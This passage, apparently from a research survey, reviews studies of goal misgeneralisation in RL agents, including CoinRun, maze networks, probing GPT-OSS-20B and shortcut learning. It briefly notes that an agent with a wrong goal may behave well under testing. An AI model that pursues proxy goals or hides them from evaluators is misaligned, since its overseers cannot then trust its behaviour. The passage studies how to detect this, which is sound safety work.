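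Such a result shows only a relative preference, because an agent with little tendency to pursue either object may still reach one more often. It therefore helps to record how often the agent reaches neither, as Brown and Young did for 276 pairs of objects. In their study, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

A choice can also depend on what the agent expects to be able to reach. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make use of this. Their agents receive a goal as an input, and the researcher asks for one of two incompatible outcomes, leaving the agent to decide which. A competent agent heads for the outcome it is more likely to achieve, so its first action shows how it has learned the environment works. With enough such questions, an observer can recover the probability P of any transition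 with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle and δ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1.

Richens and colleagues know the agent's goal and infer its model of the world. A preference test is used to infer the goal, so the two options must be equally difficult, for example by placing the objects at equal distances and swapping their positions between runs. Richens and colleagues' procedure cannot be applied to the CoinRun agent, because that agent takes no instructions.

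An agent in a maze chooses between the cheese and the corner at the square where the routes to them separate. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, call this the decision square. They studied a network from Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments that had been trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. They ran it once in each of 10,000 mazes, then discarded the mazes with no decision square and those with the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239 runs.

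The agent reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of these mazes. In others it went towards the corner, and in a few it reached neither. Mini and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Their predictions were right in 82.4 per cent of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent responds to cheese that looks close, even when the route is long.

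Neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" adequately describes this agent's goal, though a researcher who tested it in only one maze could have concluded that it was pursuing either one. The findings were mostly the same for more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions, but predictions based on the three distances were still wrong in more than one maze in six.

### Detours and matched controls

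A researcher can estimate roughly how much an object matters to an agent by placing it away from the shortest route to the main reward and measuring how far the agent will detour to reach it. A detour of k steps delays the main reward and so reduces its value by a fraction 1 − γᵏ. In CoinRun, the reduction is about 1 per cent for a 10-step detour and about 10 per cent for a 100-step detour. An agent that makes only the short detour may therefore value the object very little, while one that makes the long detour values it at roughly a tenth of the main reward or more.

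This calculation assumes that the agent weighs the length of a detour against its benefit, as its training would suggest. The agent in Keys and Chests may have valued the surplus keys or just followed a routine. Moving the keys gradually further away would help to distinguish these explanations, because an agent that weighs distance against benefit should give up at some distance. An agent that makes no detour is also hard to interpret, since it may not have recognised the object or may lack the skill to reach it.

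*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this type on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in grids described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key.

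In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Because picking it up adds no steps, even a slight bias towards the key can decide the route. But the model might take that route for a reason unrelated to the key, so Arghal and colleagues also ran it in an identical grid without one. Its routes in the two grids often differed. Its success rate was 71.4 per cent with the key and 75.5 per cent without, but with about 100 runs of each kind, chance could easily produce that difference.

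A matched control changes only the object, so any reliable difference in behaviour must come from the agent's response to it. A baseline made from a different policy, such as Armstrong and colleagues' random moves to the right, also differs from the agent in skill. If the agent is indifferent to the object, either comparison rules out only one candidate goal.

Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed their grids and swapped the start with the goal. These changes keep the task equally difficult, and none significantly affected the model's performance. A mirrored CoinRun level would be an interesting counterpart, because the coin and the end of the level would both be on the left, and only an agent with the goal "move right" would go right. However, the mirrored images might be too unfamiliar for the agent to act coherently.

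### Choosing the next test

An observer who is free to design environments can choose tests systematically. Amin and Singh, whose mazes appeared earlier, give a rule for doing so when only some environments are available. The observer keeps the set of all reward functions that fit the behaviour seen so far. For each available maze, the observer finds the possible behaviour that would rule out the fewest of these functions. The observer then tests the agent in the maze whose least informative behaviour would rule out the most.

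This step-by-step rule is provably nearly as good as the best possible plan. If the best plan with n mazes is certain to eliminate a given volume of reward functions, the rule will eliminate at least 99 per cent of that volume with about 4.6n mazes. The number of mazes needed grows with the logarithm of the desired precision.

The rule also explains why the permeable wall was a good choice. After one level with a moved coin, more such levels would add little, because an agent with any of the remaining goals would run past the coin. Those goals lead to different behaviour at the permeable wall, so whatever the agent does there rules out some of them.

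Amin and Singh's guarantees hold only if the agent behaves optimally in every new environment. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language model agents meet this condition, and the CoinRun agent does not meet it. It acts on what it learned in training, when walls were solid, and it received no information that this had changed.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. This is true even if the agent always does what it believes is best and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watched it.

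In one example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B for patients, 40 per cent of whom naturally have good blood pressure. Treatment A succeeds in 40 per cent of patients and B in 60 per cent. The system will now treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Two models of the illness fit all the earlier observations. Under one, A will now succeed in 20 per cent of patients and B in 80 per cent. Under the other, A will succeed in 80 per cent and B in 40 per cent. An observer cannot know which model the system has learned, and so cannot know which treatment it will choose.

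Bellot and colleagues also calculate how much the observations do reveal. In this example, the system must expect the success rate of B to exceed that of A by at least

P_B(good pressure, success) + P_A(good pressure, failure) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4.

Swapping the treatments in the same formula gives −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these numbers were positive. When good blood pressure is rarer in the earlier data, both numbers move towards −1, the value they would have without any data. The standard CoinRun generator never puts a coin in the middle of a level, so behaviour in its levels is about as uninformative as this theory allows.

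These are worst-case results, and many of the models they allow may be implausible for a given neural network. They also cover only what can be inferred from behaviour, so examining the agent's internals might reveal more.

### Recognising a goal from a list

Goal recognition means working out which of several known goals an agent is pursuing before the agent reaches it. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains one policy for each candidate goal by imitating demonstrations of agents pursuing that goal. It then compares the observed actions with those each policy would take in the same states, and chooses the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared difference.

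GRAIL can learn an agent's habits because it uses imitation. Elhadad and colleagues give the example of a person who walks to the grocery through a park in the north, although another route is equally short. If this person sets off to the east, a method that assumes only that people take efficient routes cannot distinguish between the grocery and the workplace as the goal, while GRAIL picks the workplace. In small grids where the agents had such habits, GRAIL's scores were nearly perfect, while a method that learned an optimal policy for each goal scored 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

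The method needs a complete list of goals and demonstrations that differ from goal to goal. On standard CoinRun levels, a demonstration of reaching the coin looks the same as one of reaching the end. The two imitation policies would therefore learn the same behaviour, so neither would fit a new run better except by chance. If "reach the end" were missing from the list, the method would report the coin as the goal.

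An agent's goal can also be hard to identify when the possible goals differ. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the most accurate of four models identified the goal in about 14 per cent of cases when given a tenth of the agent's path and in 56 per cent when given the whole path.

### Attribution maps

Arghal and colleagues give two reasons for looking inside an agent as well as observing its behaviour. First, when an agent lacks the ability to reach a goal, its behaviour alone can suggest that it isn't pursuing that goal. Second, an agent with a wrong goal may behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal. The second reason hardly applies to a CoinRun agent, but the first applies to any agent in an unfamiliar level.

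An attribution map shows which parts of an image a network's output is most sensitive to. Langosco and colleagues made such maps by computing how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly, then blurring the results and laying them over the image. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin in both training and test levels. Enemies and saws occasionally stood out too.

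The maps are difficult to read. The sign of an attribution should show whether a pixel raises or lowers the estimate, but saws, which kill the player, sometimes appeared to raise it. Langosco and colleagues therefore used only the size of the attributions. They concluded that the wall seems to affect the critic's estimate more than the coin does, though the coin may also have some effect.

A small change in a pixel's brightness is also different from removing an object. The comparison of 950 images with and without a coin is better evidence because it tests the coin's presence directly. A larger limitation of both analyses is that they examine the critic and not the actor.

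In a forum comment, a reader pointed out another problem with interpretability work on CoinRun from 2021. The researchers had trained the network on the original version of the game, which has velocity squares in the corner of the image, but tested it on levels from the Procgen version, which leaves them out. The test images therefore differed from the training images in more than the position of the coin. The 2022 paper describes both its training and test levels as Procgen levels, so this objection does not obviously apply to its results.

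The reader also questioned how the researchers had looked for a coin feature, because they had used the changed levels both to select the most important patterns of activity in the network and to measure how much those patterns contributed to the critic's estimate. This method could miss a pattern that responds to coins if the pattern contributes little in those levels. Its contribution could be small because the network no longer detects the coin in its new place, or because it detects the coin but makes little use of it. A weak attribution doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

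### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini and colleagues altered the activity inside a network to see whether the agent's destination would change. Their maze network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, it represents the image in 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers called activations. The team compared these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels with high activations wherever the cheese was.

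To test whether these 11 channels affect the agent's choices, researchers copied the channels' activations from one maze into the network while it was processing another. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, copying from such a maze changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze.

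The difference is good evidence that the channels influence behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese. The 11 per cent shows that they also carry other information. In the remaining 60 per cent of cases with a different location, the action may have stayed the same because it was also right for the new location, or because other parts of the network still detected the real cheese.

Mini and colleagues then set one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability, per step, of following the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than either edit, so the network has other ways of tracking the cheese that the team did not find. The agent was harder to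 steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner.

They also tried a second type of edit. They subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese at the decision square in a sample of 100 mazes, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so. With a similar vector for the corner, adding it attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Neither vector could therefore be used to both strengthen and weaken a goal.

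The study's method of finding goals has some limits. The team picked the channels by eye, adjusted the size of their edits by hand, and knew from earlier experiments that the cheese and the corner were the two places to consider. Most importantly, the network tracked the cheese, but the agent still went past it in many mazes, so finding the intended goal inside a network doesn't prove that the agent pursues it. Failing to find it could be informative only if the search was thorough, and this one missed some of the network's ways of tracking the cheese.

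### Probing an agent for its goal

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some fact from another network's activations. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B while it navigated the grids. The probes could recover the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as some of the agent's upcoming moves. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this approximate internal map. After the model reasoned about its move, its activations contained less information about the layout and longer plans, and more about the next action.

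Probing can help to explain mistakes. If a model moves away from the goal, but the probe's output places the goal in the direction the model moved, the model may be pursuing the right goal and be wrong about where it is. Behaviour alone would not distinguish this from indifference to the goal.

But the researchers had to train the probe on examples labelled with the true location of the goal, which the model had received in its instructions. On standard CoinRun levels, the coin is always by the end wall, so a probe trained to locate the coin could score well by detecting the wall. Even a probe that detected the coin itself would show only that the activations contain this information. Editing the activations, as Mini and colleagues did, is a stronger test because it shows whether the agent uses the information.

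### Before a distinguishing level is known

All the behavioural tests in this section need levels where the candidate goals lead to different actions, because an agent's play on standard CoinRun levels doesn't show whether it is pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

Internal methods do not face the same barrier in principle, because a network's weights determine its response to every possible image, including images of levels that nobody has built. Two agents that behave identically in training can have different weights, and a good enough analysis could find the difference.

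The attribution maps come closest to doing this. They highlighted the end wall on ordinary training images, so a researcher who saw them before anyone had moved the coin would have had a reason to test whether the agent needed the coin. But the maps would have suggested the wrong goal, since the agent does not stop at the wall. They might also raise false alarms. The critic of an agent that pursues the coin could be sensitive to the wall because the wall helps predict when the coin is near. Researchers would have to know how often this happens to use such maps for detection.

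The other studies of network internals relied on more prior knowledge. The comparison of images with and without a coin treats the coin and the end of the level as separate candidate goals. Mini and colleagues chose their network because it was known to pursue the wrong goal. Editing an image or an activation can be easier than building a new level, but the researcher still has to know what to vary.

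Therefore, none of these methods has been shown to detect a wrong goal reliably before someone has found a distinguishing level. A fair trial would include some agents trained only on standard levels and others trained on levels where the coin had been moved, until they pursued the coin. Researchers would have to sort the agents using only their weights and their play on standard levels. Until a method passes such a trial, internal evidence is most useful for suggesting which levels to build. Researchers can also search for distinguishing levels automatically. The regret-based training methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested can do this without a list of candidate goals.

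## Why an agent learns one fitting goal rather than another

The rewards in standard CoinRun levels are consistent with both getting the coin and reaching the end of the level, so they cannot explain why the agent learned to move right rather than to seek the coin. The explanation must lie in how the agent learns and how the levels look to it.

Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to learn one solution rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. Every method has one, because the data alone do not determine what to do in a new situation. In a game-playing agent, it depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights, the training algorithm and the format of the images. It can also differ between parts of one agent. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared most of a network and were trained on the same levels, yet they learned different proxies.

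### Two conditions and two hypotheses

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training levels must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorise action sequences, and it fails in new levels because it lacks the capability to solve them. Second, some proxy goal must correlate with the true goal in training but correlate much less, or even negatively, at test.

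Both conditions follow largely from the definition of goal misgeneralisation. An agent without robust skills cannot competently pursue anything in a new level, and an agent that does well in training must be pursuing something that correlates with the reward there. But the conditions are not sufficient, since an agent that meets both could still learn the true goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar general result, that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. The result does not establish which goal an agent will learn.

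Langosco and colleagues conclude that which goal an agent learns depends mainly on inductive bias, because most realistic tasks need diverse training and contain many proxies. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the true goal. A proxy may be easier because it uses simpler features, or features that the network is biased towards for some other reason. It may also be easier because it is denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

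The agent never receives any reward for the proxy, so it is not obvious why density should matter. The critic may be one reason. In Keys and Chests, picking up a key usually comes before opening a chest, so the critic's estimate should rise as soon as the agent has a key. This gives the actor a learning signal at the key, well before the reward. However, the critic reinforces every useful intermediate step in this way, and agents do not overvalue all of them. Langosco and colleagues also cite a 2010 finding that agents with limited experience often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy reward. That finding concerns agents that the designer rewards for the proxy, which did not happen in their own games.

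They tested only part of this account. Misgeneralisation became less frequent when they weakened the link between the proxy and the true goal in training, which supports the second condition. For the first, they rely on earlier Procgen results about memorisation. They did not vary a proxy's simplicity or density while keeping everything else the same. They suggest density only as a possible reason for the key collecting, and they write that "move right" appears easier to learn than "move to the coin" without separately measuring how hard either is. They leave which proxies agents are most likely to learn to future work.

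### A yellow gem or a red line

One experiment compares colour and shape directly. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs. The yellow line was at a random position in training, so location could not serve as a proxy. The result fits the simplicity hypothesis, because a single pixel can show an object's colour but not its shape.

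Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this experiment. The game shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, and the largest mazes have 25 by 25 squares, so a square can be only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image erased the line completely about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time. In many runs, the agent may have gone to the gem because it could not see the line.

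They therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours whose shapes remain visible to the agent. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000. They started with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training levels. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. This suggests that poor visibility did not fully explain the original result.

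When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line, while others still went for the yellow gem. The researchers attribute this to how computers store colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel.

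An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a yellow gem but not a red line. A green line looks the same in that channel as the yellow line from training, and the agent chooses it over the gem. An agent that relies on the red channel chooses the gem instead, because a green line is dark in that channel. On this account, the choice of channel is arbitrary and can change with the random seed. Shape would also matter, since the agent that relies on the green channel detects both the green line and the gem but chooses the one with the familiar outline.

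The background textures in the maze are not equally bright in all three channels, which may explain why the red and green lines gave different results. The results were much more similar with plain black backgrounds. Among agents trained on these backgrounds, the preference between a red and a green line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line, so the channel explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where it is visible in only one channel, and expected no misgeneralisation. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, which the researchers could not explain.

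Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. A much smaller sample would probably have missed such an agent. A preference found in a single trained agent may therefore be due to chance, even if other agents were trained the same way.

### Agents trained on one goal and then another

Brown and Young investigated how an agent's preferences depend on everything it has trained on. Each of their mazes is 8 by 8 squares and contains a goal object, which is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each earlier step gives a reward of -0.1.

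The researchers first trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue as a second goal because red and blue each occupy one colour channel and so would be equivalent. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in the main analysis. For a later part of the study, they trained another 190 agents with unrewarded distractor objects, for a total of 298.

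For the tests, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each pair was a separate test environment in which every agent played 100 episodes. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training did not require an agent to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. To test whether agents did so anyway, Brown and Young used the Elo system from chess to give each object a single score for each agent. The difference between two objects' scores determines how likely the agent is to choose one over the other. They estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's choices in the rest. The predictions matched the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Brown and Young excluded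 pairs in which the agent chose the two objects at rates within 10 percentage points of each other, so the figure does not cover near-ties.

Because the scores were consistent, averaging them over all objects that share a feature showed how much an agent values that feature, such as redness or being a cross. Shape usually affected preferences more than colour did. The cross was the strongest feature and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. One exception was an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

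Early goals persisted in agents trained in two stages. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. On average, agents valued a feature of their first goal much more than did agents whose first goal had a different feature but whose training was otherwise the same.

An early goal can also inhibit the learning of a new one. When an agent trained on one red object was then trained on a red cross, it came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later played with the light, because the light already predicts the food.

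Inhibition makes the order of training matter when two goals share a feature. The cross shape then often ends up with a much lower value if it belongs to the second goal rather than the first. Reversing the order makes no large difference when the goals share no features.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. The method simulates training with a few variables instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters.

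1. A list φ describes an object by ten features, four colours and six shapes. It has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others.
2. A list w contains one adjustable weight per latent variable, also ten in all. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw, where S is the saliency matrix. In the simplest case, S contains one number per feature, its saliency, and each feature of an object adds its saliency times its weight to the object's value. The full matrix also lets training on one feature affect the value of another.
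3. The values determine the choices. In a maze with objects a and b, the probability of reaching a first is exp(vₐ) / (exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. To simulate training on a goal, the method repeatedly adjusts w to increase p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the goal when it is the only object, and h(p) is the entropy of that outcome, which is highest when p is one half. Each adjustment is proportional to (1 − τv)p(1 − p)Sᵀφ. It shrinks to zero when v reaches 1/τ, so 1/τ acts as a target value for the goal.
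5. If there is a second stage, it starts from the weights at the end of the first.

If a stage continues until the goal reaches its target value, the new weights are

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The numerator in the brackets is the gap between the goal's current value and its target. Multiplying by Sᵀφ spreads the change over the goal's features, with more going to the more salient ones. Geometrically, the formula moves w to the nearest point where the goal has its target value.

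Suppose the saliency is 1 for every colour and 2 for every shape, the target value is 5 and all weights start at 0. An agent first trains on a red cross. The sum of the squared saliencies is 1² + 2² = 5 and the gap is also 5, so the factor in the brackets is 1. The weight for red becomes 1 and the weight for the cross becomes 2. Red therefore adds 1 × 1 = 1 to an object's value and the cross shape adds 2 × 2 = 4, so a blue cross is worth 4 and a red ring is worth 1. Shape has twice the saliency of colour but contributes four times as much, because saliency scales both the change in a weight and the weight's effect on the object's value.

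The agent now trains on a red ring, which is already worth 1, or 4 less than its target. The factor is 4/5 = 0.8, so the weight for red rises from 1 to 1.8 and the weight for the ring from 0 to 1.6. Red now contributes 1.8 and the ring 3.2, which gives the red ring its target value of 5. The red cross has also risen, to 1.8 + 4 = 5.8, though the agent hasn't trained on it again.

| Object | Value after training on the red cross | Value after further training on the red ring | Value after training on the red ring only |
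|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 5 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Red ring | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Blue cross | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Blue ring | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |

The table shows several effects that Brown and Young observed in their agents. The cross keeps its value through the second stage, red becomes stronger, and the ring adds only 3.2 instead of the 4 it would have added without the earlier training. Brown and Young also found that training on one feature can change the value of another, which the worked case leaves out because it gives each feature only its own saliency. In a maze with both red objects, the formula in step 3 predicts that the agent will choose the old goal about 69 per cent of the time, even though it trained on the new goal more recently.

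Training in the opposite order would give the red ring a value of 5.8 and the red cross 5. If the second goal were a black ring, which shares no feature with the red cross, both goals would end up with a value of 5 in either order.

### How well the method predicts

The real model has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the entries of S, τ and a common starting weight. Brown and Young fitted them to the choices of all 298 agents and then compared the model with simpler versions. The scores below measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, and a perfect prediction scores 0.

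| Version | Fitted to all agents | Tested on held-out training histories | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of training | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| No influence between different features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

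Forgetting the first goal makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the goals makes little difference. One reason may be that order matters only for agents trained on two goals with exactly one feature in common, which were 40 of the 108 agents in the main analysis. Even for these, the effect can be modest. In the worked case, training on both red objects at once would give each a value of 5, compared with 5.8 and 5 for training in sequence. Brown and Young add that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

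The last column is the best evidence for the method because it tests the model on a kind of agent it had not learned from. The model learned only from agents with a single goal, but it predicted the preferences of agents with two goals far better than a baseline that assigned equal probabilities.

The fitted numbers also reproduce the exceptions to the rule about shape. On a scale where the colour in the worked case would score 1 and the shape 4, the cross scores 8.9, the ring and the plus 6.1 each, and the diamond 3.5. Blue scores 4.8, red 4.5 and black 1.6. Red scores lower than the cross but higher than the diamond, which matches the preferences of the agents trained on a red cross and a red diamond.

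Brown and Young used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, so nobody knows whether the saliencies would be similar in other settings. They also trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many related training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds, which is reasonable for averages over many agents. The argument is weaker for individual agents, such as the one trained on a red diamond, because preferences varied so much with the seed in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments.

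The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. A red cross and a blue ring together must then be worth as much as a red ring and a blue cross. An agent that wanted only red crosses would break this rule. When the researchers fitted a separate value to every object for each agent, the score was 0.092. It worsened to 0.125 when they required each agent's values to add up over features, so some of the agents' preferences depended on combinations of features. The model also works only with the features that the researchers list. These don't include location or direction, so it cannot currently represent "move right".

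### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

Langosco and colleagues' agent chose by colour, while Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape. Object size may partly explain the difference. Brown and Young drew each square at 16 by 16 pixels, which is enough to tell a cross from a ring. In the largest of the original mazes, an object covered only one to four pixels, so the agent could hardly have used its shape. But size cannot be the only reason, because most agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line even in the 5-by-5 mazes, where both shapes were visible.

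The choice of colours probably matters too. A yellow gem and a yellow line are both bright in the red and green channels, while a red line is bright only in the red channel. Brown and Young used red, green and blue, which share no bright channel. The background can also affect which objects look alike to the agent. Brown and Young's floor must be lighter than black, since agents could find black goals on it. If it is white, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as dark crosses in the green channel. An agent that relied on this channel would treat them as the same object and seem to prefer shape to colour.

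The studies also differ in their networks and what they measured. Langosco and colleagues used the IMPALA network and a single pair of test objects. Brown and Young used a network with fewer layers, only three of them convolutional, and averaged over many pairs. If they had used only a red diamond as the training goal, their results would have suggested that colour is stronger.

Brown and Young point out that their result agrees with earlier findings that convolutional networks classify objects by shape rather than colour. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes contrary findings from tests with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection showed a texture bias of 57.1 to 82.8 per cent, depending on their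 architecture, while people almost always classified by shape.

These results do not support a general rule that agents prefer colour over shape, or the reverse. Neither study ran an experiment that could explain the difference. Such an experiment would train both networks in both mazes, with several seeds each, and vary the colours and the size of the objects separately.

### Measuring simplicity before training

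A popular explanation for all these preferences is that networks learn the simplest goal that fits. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, gives an intuitive argument for this but reports no experiments. In this argument, encoding a simple goal fixes only a few of a network's parameters and leaves the rest free, so more parameter settings correspond to simple goals than to complex ones, and training is more likely to produce a network with a simple goal.

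It is hard to decide which goal is simpler. The post compares "go to end of the level" with "pick up coin and go to end of level" and finds the first much simpler. But the second goal contains the first, so it is bound to look more complex. The designer's actual goal was just to reach the coin, which is as short to state as reaching the end. If an agent had learned to pursue the coin, someone could have argued that a coin is simpler to recognise than the end of a level. Colour likewise looks simpler than shape, but an agent that preferred shape would cast doubt on that judgement. Calling a goal simple after an agent has learned it explains nothing, because any goal the agent learned could be called simple.

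Researchers can use simplicity to predict which goal an agent will learn if they measure it independently of the agent's choice. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this for image classifiers. They trained three types of network on images of objects whose colour, scale, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images where these cues disagreed. All three networks relied on colour far more than on any other cue. One of them, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

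The team then measured each cue's complexity separately. They trained versions of ResNet20 of different sizes to classify images by one cue alone, and recorded the smallest version with a training error below 1 per cent. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. This order matches the order of preference. A random ranking of four cues would match once in 24 times, so the evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The measurement also applies to one family of networks and one set of images. Applying it to Brown and Young's mazes would have given the wrong prediction for most of their agents.

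Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features and made one more available by amplifying its signal. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied on the more available one. With enough amplification, they over-relied on it even when it was less predictive, indicating the right label 85 per cent of the time compared with 90 per cent for the other feature. This bias was small in linear models and grew with the depth of the network. In images, an object became more available when it covered more pixels.

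These experiments give stronger evidence of causation than the maze studies, because the researchers set the availability before training. Hermann and colleagues also cite a way to measure availability in advance when nobody has set it. Research from 2020 found that when two features are equally predictive, a network typically favours the one that a linear probe could read more easily from its activations before training.

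A reader of the forum post suggested that the order in which a network learns features might matter more than the number of settings that encode them. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) provides some support for this in supervised learning. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how an update on one example changes a network's output on others. The kernel assigns each feature a number λ, and the error on that feature shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. The network therefore learns features with a large λ first. For very wide networks, the kernel is fixed at the start, so the order can be predicted before training.

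In their theory and in several image datasets, shortcut features had larger values of λ than the features the designers intended, and still had more influence after training. But this is partly because the shortcuts were present in most training examples, 95 per cent in some datasets. In CoinRun, every training level has both the coin and the end wall, so frequency could not explain a preference for one over the other.

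All three studies used classifiers, which learn from a fixed set of examples. A reinforcement learner's actions influence what it sees, which could change the order in which it learns. Researchers could still make similar measurements for CoinRun by checking, before training, whether a linear probe detects the coin or the end wall more easily in the untrained network's activations. They would need images in which the coin and the wall appear separately, so they would already have to suspect that the agent might confuse the two. If the wall were easier to detect, they would predict that the agent would head for the wall. That prediction would match what the critic valued, but the actor kept moving right, which does not require the network to recognise a goal at all.

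## Choosing training levels that separate the goals

Predicting which of several goals an agent will learn is hard when they all fit the training reward, but a designer can change the training levels so that fewer goals fit. In CoinRun, the designer can place the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end in some levels. An agent that runs past the coin then earns less reward during training, which tends to make the training algorithm change the agent's behaviour. How well this works depends on how often such levels occur and how much reward the agent loses in them.

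### How much variation was enough

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the percentage of training levels with a randomly placed coin. With random coins in just 2 per cent of levels, agents ran to the end without the coin much less often, and higher percentages reduced this behaviour further. In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2 per cent is about 2,000 levels.

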